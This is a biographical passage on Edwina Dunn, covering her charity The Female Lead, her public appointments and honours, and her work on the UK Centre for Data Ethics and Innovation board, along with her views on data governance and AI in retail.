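In the 2021 interview, Dunn said it had been hard to repeat her first success. She had thought that, having created dunnhumby, she could create something else by force of will. "It doesn't work like that," she said, and put much of the difference down to timing. She did not name Starcount, but it was her main commercial venture in those years.

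### The Female Lead

Dunn launched The Female Lead in 2015 to give girls a wider choice of role models, and said the project had given her "a new lease of life". It grew out of the What I See Project, a not-for-profit scheme that filmed women from around the world talking about their experiences, including students and professors at Lucy Cavendish College, Cambridge. Dunn told Currie in a March 2025 interview for the accountants' magazine CA that the only role models offered at her own school had been Florence Nightingale and Marie Curie.

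Her money from dunnhumby made the charity possible. It was still small in 2021, with eight staff. Its first large project was a book of portraits and interviews, *The Female Lead: Women Who Shape Our World*, published in February 2017. The charity has donated 18,000 copies to schools and universities in the UK and the United States, according to her official government biography, *Edwina Dunn OBE*. According to Currie's article, the book went to 25,000 schools. Donations may have continued after the biography appeared, but the official figure is safer.

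In February 2021 The Female Lead published a study of the gender pay gap, which concluded that society conditions women to feel less entitled and that they earn less as a result. It called this the "entitlement gap" and began a campaign to close it. The radio presenter who summarised the study did not describe its sample or method. The conclusion needs strong evidence, because women whose employers have underpaid them for years may well come to expect less. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure expectations before pay diverged, or change expectations and see whether pay changed too.

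Dunn told Currie about a later survey of 8,000 women around the world, 35% of whom did not think that having both a career and a baby was sustainable. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point, so how the women were recruited matters far more than sampling error. Dunn did not explain how the charity found them, and women who follow a campaign about women's careers may differ substantially from those who do not. The interview also gives no figure for men, so readers cannot tell how far the worry is particular to women.

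In her 2025 book, *When She's in the Room*, Dunn argues that institutions overlook women, that this also harms men, and that the remedy is to change workplaces, communities and women's own expectations, with more women in leadership and equal progression in pay. The publisher's description, as given by the British Library, describes the book as a "data-based guide" with research, models and simple actions, but cites no particular study or result.

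She put the argument to Currie in commercial terms, saying that women make 70% of all buying decisions and that companies could double their turnover if they learned to "speak 'woman'". She gave no source for the 70% figure and no example of a company that had doubled its turnover this way. If women did account for 70% of a company's sales, it would have to increase its sales to them by about 143% to double its turnover, assuming that sales to men stayed the same. Her more modest point, that businesses lose sales when they treat all women over 40 as alike, is much easier to accept, and is the argument for segmentation that she had been making since the 1990s.

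### Public appointments

Dunn's first government post was at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. As a non-executive director, she advised and questioned the officials who ran it. Her brief was data and digital services, including rules on data sharing. UKCES dates her appointment to 2012, other profiles to 2013, and the timeline printed with Currie's interview to 2014. The UKCES date seems the most reliable because it comes from a government website and was apparently published while she held the post. She left in 2016.

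From 2014 to 2017 Dunn chaired Your Life, a campaign with government backing and private sponsors that encouraged 14- to 16-year-olds to study science and maths. It aimed to raise the numbers taking A-level maths and physics by 50% in three years, with a focus on girls. It also produced a careers app, Future Finder. In the same period she sat on the Digital Economy Council, which advised the minister Ed Vaizey.

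Since 2013 she has been a trustee of the Science Museum Foundation, a charity that raises money for the museum. Currie's timeline lists her on the board of the Science Museum Group, but both UKCES and Lucy Cavendish College name the Foundation.

The Geospatial Commission was closer to her training as a geographer. This expert committee sets the UK's strategy for location data, such as maps and addresses, and promotes its use. Starcount announced that David Lidington, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, had appointed her as one of four new independent commissioners, alongside Kate Barker, Kru Desai and Steve Unger. The appointment dates from 2019, after she had joined the board of the CDEI.

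### Honours

Dunn received an OBE in the 2019 Birthday Honours "for services to Data and Business in the UK". The University of Derby had given her an honorary doctorate in business administration in 2012, and Kingston University later honoured her and Humby together. Lucy Cavendish College invited her to become an honorary fellow in 2014. The Market Research Society, the industry's professional body, made her a patron that November (Daily Research News, *Edwina Dunn Becomes MRS Patron*, 2014) and has also made her an honorary fellow. Fashion 4 Development, a campaign that uses the fashion industry to support development work, gave her its 2018 Women's Champion Award for her work with women.

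## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and her views on AI

### An adviser without powers

The government announced the CDEI in its autumn 2017 Budget and asked it to find gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out good practice, and tell ministers where they needed new policy or regulation. According to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, the CDEI's first two projects were on how companies use data to shape what people see online and on bias in algorithmic decisions.

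The same announcement called the CDEI an independent adviser, and it could only give advice. SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018), a legal news report, said it would not act as a regulator. The report also wrongly said that the CDEI had a statutory footing, meaning that it was based on an Act of Parliament. Three years later, ministers were still explaining why they did not plan to give it a statutory footing.

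The lack of powers was partly deliberate. Roger Taylor, the founder of the healthcare-data company Dr Foster, chaired the CDEI from 2018. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (2021), he explained that the risks of AI depend on where people use it, so a self-driving car and a diagnostic tool raise different problems. On this view, each sector's regulator should make the rules, with expertise from a central body. The European Union was moving towards a single AI law instead. Taylor preferred the British approach, but thought the UK had lost ground and had yet to show that its model worked. The model is also a poor fit for government's own use of AI, because a ministry that uses an algorithm to predict welfare fraud has no obvious sector regulator.

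### Dunn's three posts

After an open competition, the government appointed Dunn and ten others to the CDEI's first board for two years from 26 November 2018. The others included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the Bishop of Oxford and the fertility specialist Robert Winston. She became deputy chair in November 2020, according to *Edwina Dunn OBE*. At the board meeting on 26 November 2020, Taylor congratulated her and said she would lead the board's part in a project to clarify the CDEI's role. The minutes do not record what she wanted that role to be.

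Taylor's term ended in the summer of 2021, and on 10 September the government named Dunn interim chair while it looked for a permanent one. She held the post for 16 months and announced her departure on 24 January 2023. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, took over, also as interim chair. The government closed the board without appointing a permanent chair.

When Dunn joined the board, it was about to review online targeting, and she was still chief executive of Starcount, which helped companies target people by their interests. The government's announcement named Starcount, but neither the announcement nor The Record's critical 2023 report, *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, discusses whether someone from the loyalty-data business belonged on the board. Her knowledge of how companies do this kind of targeting was also a reason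 to appoint her. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) later set out terms of reference under which it published a register of members' interests and required them to follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

### The 2021 reorganisation

Dunn became interim chair on the day the CDEI's purpose changed. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Whittingdale (2021) said the CDEI's main role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". It would spend less time on broad reviews and more on working with public bodies and companies to try out ways to govern data and AI. It would remain an expert committee with no statutory footing and would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS, its parent department.

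The minister's reason was that organisations needed more active help to use data responsibly. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) added that many lacked the knowledge to do so in a way the public would accept, and sometimes gave up on useful projects as a result. Whittingdale thought the CDEI's existing legal status was adequate for this work, and said Parliament could scrutinise it like any other part of the department. Taylor had also told the incoming board that policy in this area means nothing until somebody carries it out, so the idea was not only the minister's.

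The CDEI's main loss was its independence. A former senior CDEI official told The Record that when the body began, "the assumption" was that it would move out of government or gain a basis in law. It could write guidance with recruiters without a basis in law, but independence matters more when an adviser judges the government's own algorithms, because the department that owns the adviser may also want the project to go ahead. In November 2020 the old board had discussed whether the CDEI should sometimes advise a partner to halt a project. The new board could still have given such advice, but the Secretary of State appointed its members and could settle any dispute between them and the staff. The CDEI also had no separate route to Parliament if ministers ignored it.

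The official spoke in 2023, after the board had closed. In 2021 the trade association techUK welcomed the new members and the closer fit with government priorities.

### What the interim chair did

Dunn chaired the Advisory Board, while Felicity Burch, the executive director, ran the organisation. Under the terms of reference, the board was not responsible for day-to-day operations, the budget or the final approval of publications, so Dunn should not be credited with the CDEI's reports or blamed for them. The chair's job was to lead the members, pass on their views to the CDEI and promote it in Whitehall and elsewhere.

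The published minutes show her mostly in that go-between role. In October 2021 she met Julia Lopez, the new data minister, before introducing her to the board, and asked members to advise staff on where the CDEI could have most effect. In April 2022 she reported that another minister, Chris Philp, had discussed AI assurance with leading British AI companies that day. In October 2022 she described a meeting on UK-US data flows hosted by the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. She said the meeting showed the government's willingness to work with industry, academics and civil society.

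The minutes usually attribute advice to the board as a whole, so they show little of what Dunn herself argued. Burch opened and closed the July 2022 meeting, although Dunn was there. Some other members had far more technical knowledge of AI, including Lawrence, the algorithm auditor Rumman Chowdhury and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

### Three programmes

By the end of Dunn's time as chair, the CDEI had organised its main work into three programmes. The first was AI assurance, which covers tests, audits and other checks meant to show that an AI system works as claimed. Taylor explained the need for it by comparing AI with medicine. A buyer can test a bicycle by riding it, but nobody can judge a drug by swallowing one pill. Similarly, an employer who buys software to rank job applicants cannot tell from a few rankings whether it finds good staff or marks women down.

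The CDEI wanted specialist companies to carry out these checks against common standards. It worked on self-driving vehicles with the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, and on hiring software with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a trade body. But a company has little reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass it unless its customers or the law require one. In October 2022, board members suggested that regulation might persuade some users and competition might persuade others. They also recommended learning from nuclear power and cyber security, where assurance is already routine.

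The second programme, algorithmic transparency, produced a standard for public bodies to tell citizens which algorithmic tools they use and why. The CDEI developed it with the Cabinet Office, and the government released it in November 2021, as Computer Weekly reported. A former board member told The Record that central government had not adopted the standard widely. The member was also "surprised and disappointed" that the government's AI white paper did not promote it. Marion Oswald, a law professor on the board, wrote in the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that the standard deserved to be better known and more widely adopted. As long as publication is optional, ministries are least likely to disclose the tools they would rather not discuss.

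The third programme, responsible data access, was the closest to Dunn's own career. Many organisations hold data that would be useful to others but is too sensitive to share. Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods for learning from such data without exposing the people in it. One of them, federated learning, lets several banks train a fraud detector together while each keeps its customers' records on its own computers. Another, differential privacy, adds random noise to results. The census office did much the same to the small-area tables Dunn used at CACI, but differential privacy also sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person.

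The CDEI and the US government ran prize challenges to encourage these methods. The board discussed the plans in January 2022 and wanted the entries to be useful outside the laboratory. Three months later it urged the CDEI to take advice on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This matters because a privacy method can look sound until someone tries hard to extract the data. Dunn left before the winners were announced.

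It is hard to say whether the programmes worked, and the board was aware of this. In July 2022 members praised the work but pressed staff to be clearer about its aims and effects. They also called the number of report downloads a "broad and shallow" measure of success.

### Her own priorities

In her farewell post, *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023), Dunn wrote that she had personally pushed for more attention to innovation in private companies alongside the public-sector work, access to better data, and diversity and inclusion in everything the CDEI did. She believed many people could do good work with data but held back because they did not know how to use it lawfully and keep the public's trust.

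Her example of the third priority was recruitment. She thought AI could transform hiring, but wanted to make sure "that the technologies of the future are not shaped by today's biases", a concern she connected with her work at The Female Lead. If an employer has mostly promoted men, software trained on its past decisions may favour men, and more data of the same kind will only strengthen that bias.

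Checking for such bias usually requires data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which many employers are reluctant to collect. Better access to data and protection against bias can therefore support each other, although both pose some risk to privacy. Dunn does not discuss that trade-off in her post. The CDEI was working on the issue, however, and Oswald singled out its report on access to demographic data for detecting bias.

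### Does good governance earn trust?

Dunn made her main argument about governance in *Data-driven innovation needs trustworthy governance*, a 2021 article in Computer Weekly, whose contributor page lists her as deputy chair. Writing while the UK was vaccinating people against Covid-19, she argued that the pandemic had shown how useful data could be, but that public support might fade once the emergency was over. To keep that support, she said, organisations needed consistent standards and clear rules that deserved people's trust.

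She relied on CDEI research, which found that 72% of the public thought digital technology could help tackle the pandemic and that 63% wanted to know more about how the government used and shared their personal information. She wrote that support for greater use of technology was "closely related to trust in its governance". The CDEI made the stronger claim that support "depends on" such trust.

Dunn's wording is safer because neither percentage shows what would happen if governance improved. People can believe the technology could be useful, as 72% did, without trusting anyone to run it. Some of the 63% who wanted more information might trust the government less once they had it.

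The link between trust and support could also come from something else, such as general confidence in institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population has this confidence. In that half, 80% trust the rules on technology and 80% support using more of it. In the other half, both figures are 30%. Within each half, the two opinions are unrelated. A survey of everyone would still show 66% support among people who trust the rules and 41% among those who do not. Better rules would not increase support in this example, because the gap comes entirely from the difference in general confidence.

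An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could describe the same system to two random groups, tell only one that an independent body audits it, and compare support for it. The closest evidence in the CDEI's minutes is the board's remark in April 2022 that explaining uses of AI in detail "significantly increases public trust". The minutes give no figures or method for this, and an explanation is different from a rule or an audit. The board added that explaining in such detail is hard to do on a large scale.

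Taylor's parting advice suggests a rival explanation. He reported that only 8% of people thought the government's use of data about them brought them any direct benefit, and he believed this was the main reason trust was fragile. If he was right, a service that helps people find a job or manage a pension might win more support than another set of principles. Clubcard supports his view, because millions of shoppers joined for vouchers and probably few of them first looked into how Tesco governed its data. The two views are partly compatible. In its "Trust Matrix", the CDEI asked organisations to show measured benefits as well as accountability and transparency, Computer Weekly reported.

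Dunn also wrote that health services had used AI "extensively" in the pandemic. However, Data Centre Solutions' *Trustworthy data governance will unlock innovation, research suggests* reports that the CDEI found AI had played a smaller part in relief efforts than many expected, apart from vaccine research, and that conventional data analysis had helped health services more.

Part of her argument is still sound. Organisations that hold data about people should be open and accountable whether or not it makes them popular, and her phrase, governance "worthy of citizens' trust", can be read that way. But the survey cannot support the commercial promise that good governance will bring in more users and more data.

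### AI in shops, and what she has not discussed

Since leaving the CDEI, Dunn has talked about AI mainly as a retail expert. AI Summit London listed her on a panel about AI policy and data governance in June 2024, but her fullest remarks come from two interviews in early 2025. In the first, reported in Decision Marketing's *Dunn*, she predicted that AI companies would rush out products and that retailers, with the exception of Tesco, "will be bitten as their data is no good".

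She explained why in a Pinsent Masons podcast, *Retailers don't have good enough data to exploit AI*. As she had argued when making the case for Starcount, few businesses have data as rich as a grocer's, and a fashion shop that sells someone one coat learns little about them. Retailers with little customer data hoped that AI trained on public data would fill the gap, but Dunn doubted it. Her argument is persuasive for personal offers, because a model can contain plenty of information about coats but none about what a particular customer wants. It applies less to tasks such as forecasting and picking online orders, which don't need detailed data on each shopper. Tesco's chief executive said AI had improved both at the company.

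Her second argument, that AI is backward-looking because its data is historical, is weaker. She had already made the same complaint about dunnhumby's methods, and every forecast relies on past data. Her argument is still a fair warning about sudden changes in taste.

Dunn worried about how companies might misuse good tools. She had "a horror" of retailers using AI to sort customers only by the discount that makes them buy, while ignoring who buys early in the season or sets trends. Such a system could work as intended and still train shoppers to wait for the sale. She also feared that AI would become "another layer of dispassionate financial ambition" and that companies would forget the customer. She wanted directors to understand their own data and ask better questions of it. She did not call for new regulation in either interview.

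Dunn has no known statements on AI from 2026, and none from any year on catastrophic risk or on humans losing control of AI. In her farewell post, published less than two months after ChatGPT's release, she said the issue was less "can we" than "should we", and if so how. That could apply to almost any risk, but all her examples concern issues like bias, privacy and public trust.

### The end of the board and the CDEI

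The government turned to larger dangers soon after Dunn left. In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study how advanced systems might help people carry out cyber or biological attacks. Lawrence told The Record that the focus on human-level AI was "a misleading framing", because it did not settle what regulators should do now. There is no evidence that Dunn shared this view.

The Advisory Board closed on 9 September 2023, without a public announcement. The Record called this a sacking. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a written answer, the minister Camrose (2023) said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the CDEI would draw on a wider pool of experts. The dates are consistent with the minister's account, since the terms of reference appointed members for two years and Dunn had written in January that Lawrence would serve until September. But the terms also allowed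 a third year, which the government chose not to use. One member had assumed that the board would continue, and learned only around August that it would not. This member also thought that the board's varied membership had helped to keep the CDEI independent.

The CDEI kept its name for a few months longer, until February 2024, when it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It had moved from DCMS to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* said the new name described its mission more accurately. The new name also dropped the word "ethics", which Dunn and her fellow board members had found missing from the government's data strategy in 2020. In another ministerial answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) said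 the renaming had not changed the remit.

DSIT broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025, as the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced. The Government Digital Service took over its work on algorithmic transparency and privacy technology, the AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance, and the Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes. The assurance work was still going in June 2026, when techUK took charge of the industry advisory group of a new AI assurance consortium, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

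A month later the government abolished DSIT as well. The prime minister split its work among three departments on 21 July, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (Information Matters, 2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, so the assurance work has probably gone there too. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* lists digital transformation and digital inclusion under the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so the research on public attitudes has probably returned to the department where the CDEI began. The transparency standard could belong in either department, since it concerns both digital services and the government's own use of AI.
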